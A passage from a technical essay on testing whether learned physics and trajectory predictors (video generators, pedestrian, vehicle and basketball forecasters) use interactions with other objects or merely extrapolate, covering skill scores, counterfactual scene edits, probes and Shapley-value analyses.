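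The two-ball example suggests why variety might work against the extrapolation shortcut in particular. At a 50% collision rate, knowing about B saves one bit per example instead of 0.24. If a predictor that handles interactions takes 10,000 bits, as assumed earlier, Marty and colleagues' ideal learner would start using B after about 10,000 examples instead of 41,000.

More recent models also do better outside their training range. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took six video generators already trained extensively on other material and adapted them to videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake, with the ceiling's movement as an input. The lamps in training behaved like pendulums between 0.81 and 1.51 m long. When tested on objects with lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 m, three of the six models always produced swings whose timing implied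 a length below the training range for the shorter object and above it for the longer one. In the most accurate model, Wan, the implied length was typically off by at most 6.3%, whereas copying the nearest training length would have given an error of 14–17%.

Pretraining seems to have made the difference. Li and colleagues also trained two models without a pretrained generator on the same lamp videos, and on ordinary validation cases these had only about half of Wan's error. But they often failed to extrapolate to new lengths, and when a scene contained three hanging objects they merged them into one in the centre, where the lamp had been in every training video. All six pretrained models kept the objects separate. (The hanging objects don't touch, so this is a test of new numbers of objects but not of new interactions.)

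The study also contains direct evidence against pure extrapolation. Li and colleagues halved, replaced or stopped the shaking halfway through a video, so that the lamp's past motion stayed the same and only the outside influence changed. Five of the six models produced the right change in motion in at least 53 of 63 cases. But the shaking affects the lamp almost constantly, so ignoring it would cause large errors. Brief contacts were harder to predict. When Li and colleagues adapted Wan to several systems, including a block that rocks and strikes the floor, the block lost only 31% as much rotational speed at each impact as it should have.

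The size of the training signal can't fully explain this. A pendulum swings slightly more slowly when its swings are wide, and this effect made up only 0.74% of the lamp's squared displacement in training. Five models still reproduced it when given two seconds of true motion first. The slowing acts on every swing and depends only on the pendulum's own state, whereas an impact lasts only an instant and requires contact with something else.

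Architecture can also cause models to miss collisions. In *The Latent Clock*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two existing video generators the first frame of a ball about to fall. In their example, both generated balls stayed close to the true path until impact. Across 224 such tests, neither model produced an accurate bounce, and in most failures no collision happened. Fu and colleagues found a cause other than extrapolation, although the failures look just like it. The models compress each group of four to eight frames into one internal representation, while a collision lasts a few milliseconds. When Fu and colleagues trained their own generators on videos that each contained a collision, the failure rate was 30% without grouping and 66% with groups of eight. Placing more frames around the collision and training the compression step to preserve the rebound speed cut the failure rate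 from 28.1% to 4.8%.

### One missed collision in a long rollout

Predictors often forecast one short step at a time and use each output as input for the next, a procedure called a rollout. This changes the conditions even if nobody alters the scene, because the inputs come from recordings during training but from the predictor's own forecasts afterwards. Errors in one step can therefore cause errors in the next.

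Suppose a constant-velocity predictor forecasts the positions of A and B in steps of 0.1 seconds. When A hits B and stops, the predictor still moves A on by 10 cm. If the next input comes from a recording, the predictor makes only one bad forecast for each ball, because the latest positions show that A is at rest and B is moving. In a rollout, the predictor's own forecasts become its next input, so the error is never corrected. A second after the missed collision, its forecasts for A and B are both wrong by a metre, and the error keeps growing.

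The error then spreads to other objects. Suppose B is three times as heavy as A, and a third ball, C, lies a metre beyond B. The real B rolls away at half a metre per second and reaches C after two seconds. In the rollout, B never moves, and A passes through it and reaches C after one second. Even a predictor that handled every later collision correctly would set C moving a second too early. The rollout may also contain states that never occur in a recording, such as A halfway through B.

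Errors also grow in rollouts with no missed collisions. Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the first 50 points of an orbit and had it generate the next 50. Small initial errors grew until the planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding moderate random noise to the training inputs greatly reduced the problem, apparently because the network learned to predict from imperfect histories. In Li and colleagues' lamp videos, the models generated each video in two-second pieces. Replacing each model's own previous frames with true ones removed 61–76% of the later error in horizontal position.

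Some error is unavoidable when predicting the paths of colliding balls. *Four lectures on computational statistical physics* (2009) explains that the balls' curved surfaces magnify tiny differences in their paths at every collision, so even a computer's rounding errors become serious. A long forecast of several colliding balls can therefore end up far from the truth even if the predictor accounts for every collision.

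Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues (2026), in *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models*, measured errors without counting this accumulated drift. They trained models on videos of five balls bouncing in a box. For each frame of a generated video, they took the balls' positions and velocities from five frames earlier in that video and ran the true simulator forward from there. The difference between the simulator's result and the generated frame shows only how far the model broke the laws of motion within those five frames.

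Their standard model was a diffusion model, which generates all the frames of a video together by starting with random noise and removing it over many steps. Its error over five frames grew as the videos became longer and contained longer chains of collisions. With only one ball in the box, the error stayed stable at every length, so video length wasn't the cause. Some failures were what extrapolation would produce, such as one ball passing straight through another. In others, two balls merged or swapped colours.

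Diaz Chao and colleagues attribute this to a lack of step-by-step computation. The outcome of each collision determines the next one, so a model has to work through them in order, and a network with a fixed number of layers can only do so much of this in one pass. They prove that when the first frames fully determine the future, extra noise-removal steps add no capacity for step-by-step computation beyond the network's own. In their experiments, using more than about 50 of these steps brought no consistent benefit. Generating the frames in order did help, keeping the error low and nearly flat as the videos grew longer. Adding layers also helped more than widening them, up to about 30 layers. The five-ball training videos were full of collisions, so a weak reward for attending to the other balls probably doesn't explain these failures.

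*Apple-π* (2026), a broader benchmark of video models, found a similar problem. Scenes that combine several physical laws were generally harder for the models than scenes governed by one. The benchmark's analysis suggests that the difficulty lies in the transition between events, where an object's position and velocity at the end of one event become the starting point of the next.

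## Tests that show whether a predictor uses the other objects

A predictor takes the extrapolation shortcut if its forecast for an object stays the same whatever the surroundings. The direct test is to change the surroundings and see whether the forecast changes. However, this requires a scene that can be edited, and the forecast may change for the wrong reason. It makes sense to start with quick checks on recorded data, then test edited scenes, and retrain the model only if the answer is still unclear.

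### Skill against an extrapolation baseline

The cheapest check needs only recorded test scenes, the predictor's forecasts for them and the forecasts of a simple baseline. The skill score is

skill = 1 − (mean error of the predictor / mean error of the baseline)

A perfect predictor scores 100%, one that merely equals the baseline scores 0%, and a worse one has a negative score.

The skill score depends heavily on the baseline. In the two-ball example, where B blocks A's path in 4% of cases, the best predictor that uses only A's history has a mean squared error of 0.0096 m². Its skill is 99% against the "stays put" forecast, which has an error of 0.97 m², but only 4% against constant velocity, which has an error of 0.01 m². A predictor that sees B scores 100% against both. The gap between the two predictors is 1 percentage point with the "stays put" baseline and 96 points with constant velocity.

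R² is a skill score too, with the average outcome as its baseline. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on recordings of a robot arm and used its internal state to predict the force at the wrist 0.4 seconds ahead. The predictions had an R² of 0.47, while assuming the force would stay the same gave 0.31. With that assumption as the baseline, the model's skill is 1 − 0.53/0.69, or 23%.

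A predictor can still score high against constant velocity without using the other objects. Suppose the table is rough and A would roll 0.9 m in the next second if nothing were in the way. A predictor that continues A's slowing, with no information about B, scores 67%. Noise can also lower the score of a good predictor. If the recorded outcomes on the smooth table jitter by 10 cm, a predictor that handles every collision correctly scores only 50%. The ideal baseline is the best predictor anyone can train on the same data using only the object's own history, and constant velocity is a substitute that needs no training.

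### Error with and without an interaction

The next step is to sort the test windows by whether the object interacts with another during the forecast, then compute the error for each group. In the two-ball example's collisions, the best predictor that uses only the object's own history has an error of 0.2304 m², against 0.25 m² for constant velocity. That is a skill of 8%, compared with 100% for a predictor whose input includes B.

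One rule for the sorting comes from *RigidFormer* (2026), which describes a learned simulator of solid objects. It counts two objects as touching when their surfaces are less than 1 cm apart, and as never close when they stay more than 10 cm apart for five frames on either side. Doubtful cases fall in neither group. Windows should not be chosen because constant velocity predicts them badly, since that also selects for braking, turning and noise. The history must also end before contact, because constant velocity is right again once A's latest positions show it at rest.

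Collisions are harder to predict than free motion even for a good model, so high error in collisions doesn't by itself show that a predictor ignores B. Comparing the predictor with a baseline on the same collisions is more informative. Errors of the same size can also have different causes. A predictor that wrongly has A bounce back to its starting point forecasts 0 m and misses by half a metre, and one that forecasts 1 m misses by the same distance. The positions of the forecasts help distinguish these cases, because a predictor that extrapolates will produce forecasts clustered around the constant-velocity position.

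### Comparing predicted effects with true ones

Editing the scene gives much more direct evidence. The tester deletes, moves or replaces one object, runs the predictor on both versions of the scene, and subtracts one forecast from the other. The difference is the predicted effect, Δŷ, which the tester compares with the true effect, Δy. When B lies in A's path, deleting B has a true effect of 0.5 m, but the shortcut predicts no effect.

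Tan and colleagues summarise such comparisons over many scenes with

E = Σ (Δŷ − Δy)² / Σ Δy²

E is 0 if every predicted effect is exact and 1 if the model never predicts any effect. In the table near the start, the invented predictor that gets the collision wrong forecasts 0.2 m with B present and 1 m without it. Its predicted effect is 0.8 m instead of 0.5 m, so E is 0.36. E exceeds 1 when a predicted effect has the wrong sign or is more than twice the true effect. Because E depends only on differences, it separates errors in how a model responds to other objects from its other errors. A predictor that always forecasts 10 cm too far can still score 0.

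The true effect of a change to a scene usually has to come from a simulator. Resani and Shi save a simulator's complete state, including its record of contacts and its random-number generator, and run it forward twice with different actions. Replaying either run reproduces it exactly, so any difference between the two comes from the action. The same procedure works for deleting an object. They also mark the pairs of runs in which the manipulated object responds, by moving more than about 2 mm or 2 pixels depending on the task. This matters because most changes to a scene have no effect on most objects, and in those cases predicting no effect is correct. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) likewise scores separately whether a video model changes the motion that should change and whether it preserves the rest.

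Recordings of real traffic don't show what a driver would have done if the car in front had not been there. Testers can delete that car from the input and measure whether the forecast changes, but not whether it changes correctly. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted the road users that human labellers had marked as relevant, one forecasting network's error against the recorded path fell in 42.7% of the examples. Averaging the changes in error would let these decreases cancel much of the increase in other examples, so Roelofs and colleagues averaged the absolute changes instead.

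Deleting B tests only one alternative to the original scene. A predictor could pass by learning that A travels 0.5 m whenever a ball is anywhere ahead. Moving B is a more demanding test. If we ignore the balls' width, A should travel 0.2 m when B is 0.2 m ahead, 0.7 m when B is 0.7 m ahead, and a full metre when B is more than a metre ahead. Plotting the forecast against B's position shows whether the model has learned all or only part of this relationship.

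### Changing an object that should not matter

The comparison also includes a negative control, an edit that has no effect on A's true motion. Deleting or moving ball C, which is in a distant corner, should not change A's forecast. The tester averages the absolute change in the forecast over many such edits and compares it with the change from editing relevant objects.

A predictor that ignores all other objects passes this check, so a good result means little unless the model also responds to relevant objects. The comparison should also delete equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant objects. Across the models that Roelofs and colleagues tested, deleting the relevant road users changed the error by 0.145 m on average, while deleting an equal number of irrelevant ones changed it by 0.051 m. Deleting all the irrelevant ones changed it by 0.131 m, nearly as much as deleting the relevant ones,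 but this removed far more road users because only about 13% of those in a typical scene were relevant.

Another test, used by Makansi and colleagues, is to insert a random person or vehicle from another scene or another time and compare its contribution to the forecast's accuracy with that of the real neighbours. They measure these contributions with Shapley values, a way of dividing credit among inputs.

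In *Abductive World Modeling via Causal Representation Learning* (2026), hiding the target's object slot lowered a model's accuracy at predicting physical outcomes from 71.8% to 63.3%, while hiding an irrelevant object's slot lowered it only to 70.9%. The model evidently depends on the right object, but hiding the target removes information about the target itself, so this test doesn't show that the model uses anything about the objects around it.

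Whether an object is irrelevant also depends on how far ahead the model predicts. C can't affect A within one second, but within ten it might hit B and send B into A. Roelofs and colleagues told their labellers not to trace such chains. For the last car in a queue of five, for example, only the car directly ahead would count as relevant, although the first car's braking could eventually affect the last. A model that responds slightly to the front of the queue may therefore be right.

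### Retraining with less information, or with more interactions

The test that takes the most compute is to retrain the same architecture on the same data with the other objects hidden from its input. If the full model is no more accurate than this restricted model, access to the other objects has not improved its predictions. If both models output probabilities and are well trained, the difference in their average log loss estimates I(Y; S | H), the information that the surroundings S add about the outcome Y beyond the object's own history H.

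Removing the neighbours from the input of an already trained model takes less compute than training a new model without them, but it only measures how much the trained model relies on them. When Makansi and colleagues did this to Trajectron++, a forecasting network, its error on basketball recordings rose by 36%. A version trained without neighbours might have lost less accuracy, because it would have learned to make the most of each player's own past motion.

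*RigidFormer* provides a good example of the retraining test, although it withholds information about materials. The simulator normally receives each object's mass, friction and bounciness. A second version, trained in the same way, received the average values for every object instead. Its position error after 100 frames was 19% higher, with a 95% interval of 10–31%. That interval accounts for the choice of test scenes but not for chance differences between training runs, so it is safer to train both versions several times.

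The restricted version must receive no information about the other objects. In RigidFormer, one object can influence another through attention, described below, but the input for each point on an object also includes the displacement to the nearest point on another object or the ground. Removing only the attention between objects would still leave the network with fairly good information about what each object was about to hit.

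If the full version gains nothing, the architecture may be unable to learn interactions, or the training data may have been too easy to predict without them. Training the full version on data with many interactions and repeating the tests is a positive control that helps to separate these explanations. In the two-ball world, for example, B could be in A's path half the time. The data should include near misses with the same approach speed as the collisions, so that the network must use B's position to predict A's motion.

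Passing the positive control shows that an architecture can learn to use other objects, but the version trained on the original data may not have learned to.

### What internal evidence adds

Researchers can also look inside the network, most often at its attention weights. A transformer updates each object's representation with a weighted average of information from the others, and the weights show how much comes from each. In RigidFormer, attention weights between touching objects were 1.28 to 1.96 times those between objects that were never close, depending on the dataset. The ratio was still at least 1.22 when the pairs compared were the same distance apart. *Video Prediction of Dynamic Physical Simulations With Pixel-Space Spatiotemporal Transformers* (2025) describes part of a video predictor whose attention becomes active when two balls collide or when a ball hits the wall.

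These patterns suggest where to look, but they don't establish that the forecast depends on the attended object. Suppose that A's representation receives

g × (0.9 × v_B + 0.1 × v_C)

where v_B and v_C are the information from B and C, and g is a gate between 0 and 1. B gets 90% of the attention, but if g is close to 0, almost nothing arrives. RigidFormer has learned gates of exactly this kind. Even with the gate open, v_B might contain nothing about B's position, or later layers might discard it. Low attention is no proof of independence either, since in RigidFormer the distance to the nearest object arrives by another route.

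In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026), the model attends more to the hand that is moving an object, but the paper rightly calls attention an indirect measure that doesn't confirm the hand's causal role in the predictions. Resani and Shi give stronger evidence that a model's internals can mislead. They gave a model an internal mask to indicate which object an action affects first, and in every test case the mask picked out an irrelevant variable. Training on true effects didn't correct the mask, because later steps in the network could move the effect to wherever it was needed.

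The gradient of A's forecast with respect to B's position is a more direct test. It is the rate at which the forecast changes as B moves slightly. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (2020) computes such gradients for every input and output of a learned model, and uses those above a threshold to identify which outputs currently depend on which inputs. In the two-ball example, the correct gradient is 1 while B is less than a metre ahead, because moving B a centimetre further away lets A roll a centimetre further. Beyond a metre, the correct gradient is 0.

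A non-zero gradient shows that the forecast depends on B, at least slightly. The forecast can also depend on B when the gradient is zero, because gradients describe only the effect of tiny changes. In a head-on collision, for example, moving B very slightly sideways barely changes how far forward A travels, so the gradient of that distance with respect to B's sideways position is zero. Yet moving B sideways by more than its own width prevents the collision.

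Linear probes, like the formulas that read gravitational force from the planetary networks, show that information is present in a network but not that the network uses it. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, tested whether a network trained to predict a pendulum's next state used the pendulum's energy, which a probe could read almost perfectly (R² of 1.00). They overwrote the energy reading inside the network with the value from a different state and let the network finish its prediction. The resulting change in the prediction was essentially uncorrelated with the change in energy (−0.01). As controls, they repeated this with a random direction in the network's activity and with a probe trained on shuffled energy values.

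The pendulum's energy is an easy case because the angle and speed already determine what happens next, so the network doesn't need the energy. The same procedure could test whether a network uses other objects, by replacing its reading of B's position with one from a scene where B is elsewhere and checking whether its forecast for A changes accordingly. A clear change would be good evidence that the network uses B's position, but no change would be weaker evidence that it doesn't because, as Liao and Cao point out, a network may store the same information in several places and keep using the other copies.

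*Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) found a similar gap in models of fluids, where a probe read one property almost perfectly but pushing the network's activity along the probe's direction changed nothing. The paper also shows why probes need controls. Probe results were good for a model trained on real fluid motion, but no better than for models trained on fake physics or on data without any time sequence.

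Tan and colleagues make the most direct comparison between what a probe can read from a physical predictor and what the predictor's forecasts depend on. In their simulation, a robot finger pushes an object whose mass, drag and stiffness vary between episodes without changing its appearance. For each property, they measured how well a probe could read it and how strongly the forecasts depended on it. They expressed the dependence as a ratio, which is 1 if the forecast changes with the property as much as the true outcome does and 0 if it doesn't change at all.

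Extra training targets made mass much easier to read, raising the probe's R² from 0.10 to 0.48. But the ratio for the effect of a push rose only from 0.05 to 0.23, and the predicted effects became no more accurate (E went from 0.68 to 0.72). For drag, which slows a gliding object, a probe alone would have ranked two models in the wrong order. It could read drag almost perfectly from one model during glides, but that model predicted longer glides for objects with more drag. Drag was harder to read from the other model, but that model shortened its predicted glides at almost exactly the right rate, with a ratio of 1.04.

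Researchers can also recombine whole inputs and measure how the model's internal activity changes. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, gave a driving planner 9,000 camera images, each combined with three possible routes and two records of the car's past motion. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the planner's internal features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%, so the planner doesn't ignore the camera. These shares depend on how varied the chosen inputs are, though. Two very different past motions would leave a smaller share for the image than two similar ones.

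### Unfamiliar inputs and missing signals

Deleting an object can create a scene unlike any in training, and a model's prediction may change because the scene is unfamiliar rather than because the object is gone. *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this problem in a method that detects interactions by removing an object from a learned model's input. The method infers an interaction if the model then gives a much lower probability to what actually happened. But an unfamiliar input can lower that probability by itself, which falsely suggests an interaction. Roelofs and colleagues consider the same explanation for their finding that forecasts become less reliable as more irrelevant road users are removed.

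Suppose a predictor has trained only on scenes with three balls. If deleting ball C changes the forecast for ball A, the predictor may rely on C, or it may be responding to the unfamiliar number of balls. Moving C to another far corner keeps three balls in the scene, so if the forecast then stays the same, the unfamiliar number is the more likely cause of the change after deletion. Replacing an object with one from another recording also preserves the number. Makansi and colleagues reached the same conclusions whether they removed basketball players or replaced them, so this confound isn't always serious. Training on scenes with varying numbers of objects also reduces it.

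Unfamiliar input mostly makes a model look more responsive to other objects than it is. If deleting a relevant object leaves the forecast unchanged, the model did not use that object in that scene, however strange the input. The main exception is when the edit failed to hide the object from the model. Roelofs and colleagues deleted road users by marking their data as invalid, and checked that every model disregarded data with that mark.

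The other confound, discussed earlier for pedestrians, is a dataset that contains no interactions to learn from. Makansi and colleagues point out that a score near zero on their own measure indicates a failure of the model only if there is separate evidence that the neighbours had an influence. In a simulator, researchers can get this evidence by deleting objects and measuring the true effects. With recordings, they can get it by finding any other model that predicts better with the neighbours than the best model without them. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that the neighbours had no influence, because a better model might still succeed.

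Tan and colleagues address the corresponding problem for probes by training a separate network to estimate each property directly from the observations. In windows dominated by contact, probes of the model that received and predicted all the sensor data recovered drag with an R² of only about 0.12. But the separate network reached only 0.41 from the same inputs, because drag is hard to detect while a finger is pushing. That score is an achievable level of accuracy, not an upper limit.

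The table below combines the tests. "Gain" means the improvement in accuracy over the same architecture trained without the other objects. A predictor can have several faults at once, so more than one row may apply.

| Error during interactions | Forecast after changing a relevant object | Forecast after changing an irrelevant object | Gain | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Changes correctly | Stays the same | Clear | Uses the other objects correctly |
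| High, with forecasts near constant velocity | Stays the same | Stays the same | None, but clear after training on interaction-rich data | Extrapolation shortcut, with too little reward in the original data for using the scene |
| High, with forecasts near constant velocity | Stays the same | Stays the same | None, even after training on interaction-rich data | Extrapolation due to the architecture or training method |
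| Low | Stays the same, though the true future changes | Stays the same | None | The object's history encodes the others' influence, and forecasts will fail if the scene changes |
| Too few interactions to measure | No relevant objects to change | Stays the same | None for any model tried | Probably no interaction signal in the data; test on other data |
| High | Changes by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction | Stays the same | Varies | Responds to the right objects incorrectly |
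| Varies | Varies | Changes after deletion, movement or replacement | Varies | Relies on irrelevant objects |
| Varies | Varies | Changes after deletion only | Varies | Probably a reaction to unfamiliar inputs |

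## Do forecasters of pedestrians, vehicles and players use their neighbours?

Researchers have run several of these tests on networks that forecast the paths of pedestrians, vehicles and basketball players. Removing everyone around the target from the input leaves some networks' forecasts just as accurate, while removing a few parked cars changes the forecasts of others.

### Constant velocity on the pedestrian benchmarks

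The earliest of these results came from the test that is easiest to run, a comparison with constant velocity. Schöller and colleagues used ETH and UCY, two collections of recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in five scenes, from places such as university campuses. They trained networks on four scenes and tested them on the fifth, holding out each scene in turn. Over the next 4.8 seconds, the constant-velocity forecasts missed by 0.39 m on average. The two best networks that output a single path missed by 0.44 and 0.45 m, a skill of −13% and −15% relative to constant velocity, although one of them uses information about neighbouring pedestrians.

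Other networks output 20 possible paths, and testers score only the one closest to the true path. Schöller and colleagues also generated 20 paths with the constant-velocity model, by rotating its direction by random angles. Its error was then 0.28 m, compared with 0.32 m for Social GAN, the best network of this kind, although Social GAN still had the lower error in three of the five scenes.

Part of the networks' error was unrelated to neighbours. In one scene, outside a hotel, most people walk at right angles to the usual direction in the other four scenes. A simple network trained on absolute positions had an error of 1.59 m there. Using relative movements as input and randomly rotating the training paths reduced the error to 0.30 m. The original network had learned the typical directions of its training scenes, much as the star-and-moon network learned locations.

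With these corrections, Schöller and colleagues trained three versions of the same network. The average error was 0.42 m without neighbours, 0.47 m with the past positions of the 12 nearest pedestrians, and 0.44 m with those pedestrians' true future positions, which no real forecaster would have. The errors for the same three versions of a second network were 0.41, 0.45 and 0.44 m.

Schöller and colleagues concluded that interactions are too complex for the networks to predict and probably have little effect on most paths. Their results support a slightly different conclusion. A network could ignore the extra input and do as well as before, so the versions with neighbours must have learned patterns in the neighbours' positions that didn't hold in the test scene. Those versions relied on irrelevant cues rather than extrapolating, and the results don't show how much a better network could gain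 from the same input. One network that received its neighbours' true future positions still forecast a path straight through people who were standing still.

Another possibility is that each pedestrian's own history already encodes the neighbours' influence, as in the two-species example. This seems unlikely here, because networks that received only the latest step did as well as those with the full history (0.41 against 0.42 m). *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) found that two newer forecasters stopped improving after four past positions and a third after two, while a fourth, PECNet, kept improving with longer histories.

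Simple rules remain competitive on these recordings. *TrajEvo* (2025) found that hand-written forecasting rules more elaborate than constant velocity generally did worse, including the social force model, in which pedestrians attract and repel one another. It also used a language model to evolve a new rule, which beat Trajectron++, a neural network designed to use neighbours.

### Dividing the credit among the inputs

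Makansi and colleagues examined what information trained networks use. They note that most forecasters have three modules. A history encoder turns each person's or vehicle's past into a vector. An interaction encoder computes a vector for each pair of neighbours and combines those that involve the target, for example by averaging them. A decoder then produces the forecast from the target's history vector and this combined vector. The pairs form a graph with an edge between any two neighbours, so cutting the edge between a neighbour and the target removes that neighbour's influence on the target without changing the rest of the scene.

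To measure how much each input contributes to accuracy, Makansi and colleagues used Shapley values, which come from game theory. The inputs are the target's own past and each of its neighbours. Let n be their number, let G be any group of inputs that leaves out input i, and let e(G) be the network's error when it receives only G. The contribution of i is

φ(i) = Σ w(G) × [ e(G) − e(G + i) ], with w(G) = |G|! (n − |G| − 1)! / n!

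G + i is G with i added, |G| is the number of inputs in G, and the sum runs over all such groups. The weights w(G) make φ(i) equal to the average fall in error when i is added, over all the orders in which the inputs could be added one by one. Makansi and colleagues leave out a neighbour by cutting its edge, and leave out the target's past by replacing it with that of a stationary object.

If a predictor handles every collision in the two-ball example correctly, it forecasts that A will travel 0.5 m when B blocks the way. It forecasts 1 m from A's past alone and 0 m without A's past, whether or not it is given B, so the error is 0.5 m in all three cases. With both inputs, the error is zero. Whichever input is added last removes the whole error, so each gets half the credit, 0.25 m. When nothing blocks the way, A's past gets all the credit, 1 m.

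A target's neighbours change from scene to scene, so averaging each neighbour's contribution separately would mean little. Makansi and colleagues instead average the contribution of each scene's most helpful neighbour over all the scenes, and call the result the social interaction score. As a control, they compare it with the contribution of a person or vehicle inserted at random.

The score was close to zero on ETH-UCY, nuScenes and SDD (drone recordings from Stanford's campus), where random agents added to the scene contributed about as much as real neighbours. On SportVU, which tracks professional basketball players and the ball, real neighbours contributed clearly more than random ones. In one counterattack, the ball and three other players improved the forecast, and the target's own past had relatively little influence.

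The table below shows how minADE, the average distance between the true path and the closest of several forecasts, changed when Makansi and colleagues removed all edges to neighbours. The original Trajectron++ pools all neighbours of one type into a single input, even two pedestrians on opposite sides of the target. Makansi and colleagues also built a variant with a separate edge for each neighbour and a deeper history encoder.

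| Recordings | Trajectron++ | Without neighbours | Separate edges | Without neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH-UCY | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| SDD | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| nuScenes | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| SportVU | 4.86 | 6.62 | 4.78 | 7.49 |

The basketball results are a positive control, because the same architecture that made no measurable use of neighbours on three benchmarks depended on them when trained on players who constantly react to one another. The neglect on the other benchmarks must therefore come at least partly from the data. But the model matters too. Removing the neighbours on SportVU raised the error by 57% for the variant with separate edges and by 36% for the original. With neighbours, the two were almost equally accurate, so the variant's greater dependence brought little benefit. On nuScenes, the variant nearly halved the error without using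 neighbours.

Makansi and colleagues write in their summary that the networks are "unable to reason about interactions" on the common benchmarks. They are more careful in their discussion, because a small Shapley value can mean either that the neighbours don't influence the motion being predicted or that the network hasn't learned to use that influence.

Even a predictor that handles every collision perfectly can give a neighbour a small average contribution. If B blocks A's path in 4% of cases, B's average contribution is 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01 m, against 0.97 m for A's own past. Computing the score separately for scenes with interactions would be more informative.

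Scoring only the closest of several forecasts can also hide the problem. In the two-ball world, a predictor that always outputs both "1 m" and "0.5 m" has a minADE of zero without any information about B. In *TIGFlow-GRPO* (2026), the forecaster's best final position on the ETH recordings was only modestly worse without the interaction module, but the average error of all its final positions rose from 2.718 to 3.103 m, or 14%. Makansi and colleagues guarded against this for most of their models by also measuring the probability that the network gave to the true path.

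The 14% increase suggests that neighbours do carry some information in these pedestrian recordings. *Socialality Anchors* (2026) gives similar evidence. Its forecaster treats a pedestrian's companions differently from strangers, and its errors grew when the researchers removed the grouping or assigned companions at random. Putting all the neighbours in one group gave the worst results. These results show only that the trained model depends on the grouping.

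### Deleting road users who don't matter

Roelofs and colleagues found what looks like the opposite problem in driving. They had five people label each 20-second segment of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large set of recordings from self-driving cars. A road user counted as relevant if any of the five thought it influenced the car. The labellers were told to include doubtful cases, and 24% of the relevant road users were each picked by only one labeller.

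The researchers then deleted everyone else and compared the forecasts of the car's path from six models built on three architectures. The average error (minADE) rose by only 2–8%. They also report a relative change of 25–38%, which is the average absolute change per scene, counting increases and decreases alike, divided by the original average error. In most scenes the error changed by less than 0.1 m, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and in some of those by up to 8 m.

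The choice of measure explains part of the apparent conflict with Makansi and colleagues. If deleting neighbours lowers the error in some scenes and raises it in others, the average error can stay the same, as it would for a network that ignored everyone. The social interaction score avoids this cancellation because it uses only the most helpful neighbour. Its low values suggest that neighbours of any kind had little influence on the networks Makansi and colleagues tested, so the two groups of networks probably do behave differently.

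A single network can also have both faults. To predict whether one car will yield to another, it must compare their positions and speeds, and the answer changes the forecast in only a few scenes. A row of parked cars indicates something about the shape of the road in nearly every scene that has one, so a network may learn to use parked cars long before it learns to predict yielding. Roelofs and colleagues found that after some deletions, the forecasts broke the rules of the road map, which suggests that the models had been inferring the drivable area from other vehicles even though the map was in their input. Models that had overfitted the training data were also more sensitive to the deletions.

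A road user can help predict the target's motion without influencing it. For example, a car far ahead that follows a bend shows where the road goes, and a forecast that uses it may be more accurate on ordinary recordings. The conditional information I(Y; S | H) includes this kind of evidence as well as true interactions. A gain in accuracy from adding neighbours therefore doesn't show that a forecaster has learned how road users affect one another.

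Roelofs and colleagues also tried deleting road users during training. Removing them at random with a probability of 0.1 reduced the average absolute change from 0.226 to 0.209 m but raised the ordinary error from 0.900 to 0.948 m. Removing only stationary ones, which are less likely to matter, worked better, reducing the absolute change to 0.183 m and the ordinary error to 0.819 m.

In a separate experiment, the researchers used the human labels to delete only irrelevant road users from about 30,000 training scenes. The ordinary error fell from 0.395 to 0.373 m and the absolute change from 0.150 to 0.138 m. The change was still 37% of the ordinary error, down from 38%, so the training made the model more accurate but hardly less sensitive relative to its error. This method also can't teach a model how relevant road users affect the car, because it provides no examples of what would happen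 without them.

### Simulated crowds with known effects

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, raised two objections to this benchmark. First, the labels leave out indirect influence, such as the first car in a queue affecting the last. Second, neighbours who each have no effect alone can have one together. In a simulated crowd, removing more than two such neighbours often changed the target's path. The second objection is weaker against human labels than against labels made by removing one person at a time. If two pedestrians block a car, removing either one alone changes nothing, but a human labeller would presumably mark both.

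Rahimi and colleagues simulated crowds of 8 to 18 pedestrians who avoid collisions and follow one another. To find each neighbour's true effect on a target pedestrian, they removed the neighbours one at a time, reran the simulation and measured how far the target's path moved. They then checked whether six forecasters predicted a shift of the same size. The mean error in the predicted shift was 0.02–0.05 for irrelevant neighbours, 0.33–0.72 for those with a direct influence and 0.35–0.72 for those with only an indirect one.

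The large errors for relevant neighbours are more informative than the small errors for irrelevant ones, because a forecaster that ignored every neighbour would also have small errors for irrelevant ones. Most of the shifts predicted by AutoBots, a widely used forecaster, were too small, especially for indirect influence, which is a partial form of the extrapolation shortcut. The forecaster with the lowest ordinary error (0.237) had the largest errors for relevant neighbours, so choosing a model by ordinary error alone would have selected the worst one on this test. The measure also compares only the sizes of the shifts, so a forecaster that moved the path the right distance in the wrong direction would get a perfect score.

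Rahimi and colleagues then used the simulated effects for training. They added a loss that made the network's representation of a scene change more when they removed an influential neighbour than when they removed a less influential one. They trained AutoBots on this task in simulation while also training it to forecast real recordings. On ETH-UCY, it outperformed the standard version with only a quarter of the real data. Adding the simulated scenes as extra training examples worked less well, so the benefit probably came from the information about effects. This is further evidence that neighbours matter in ETH-UCY and that standard training misses some of their influence. On basketball recordings, the average error fell only slightly, from 0.562 to 0.544 m. Deleting irrelevant neighbours during training gave 0.569 m.

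### Retests on vehicle forecasters

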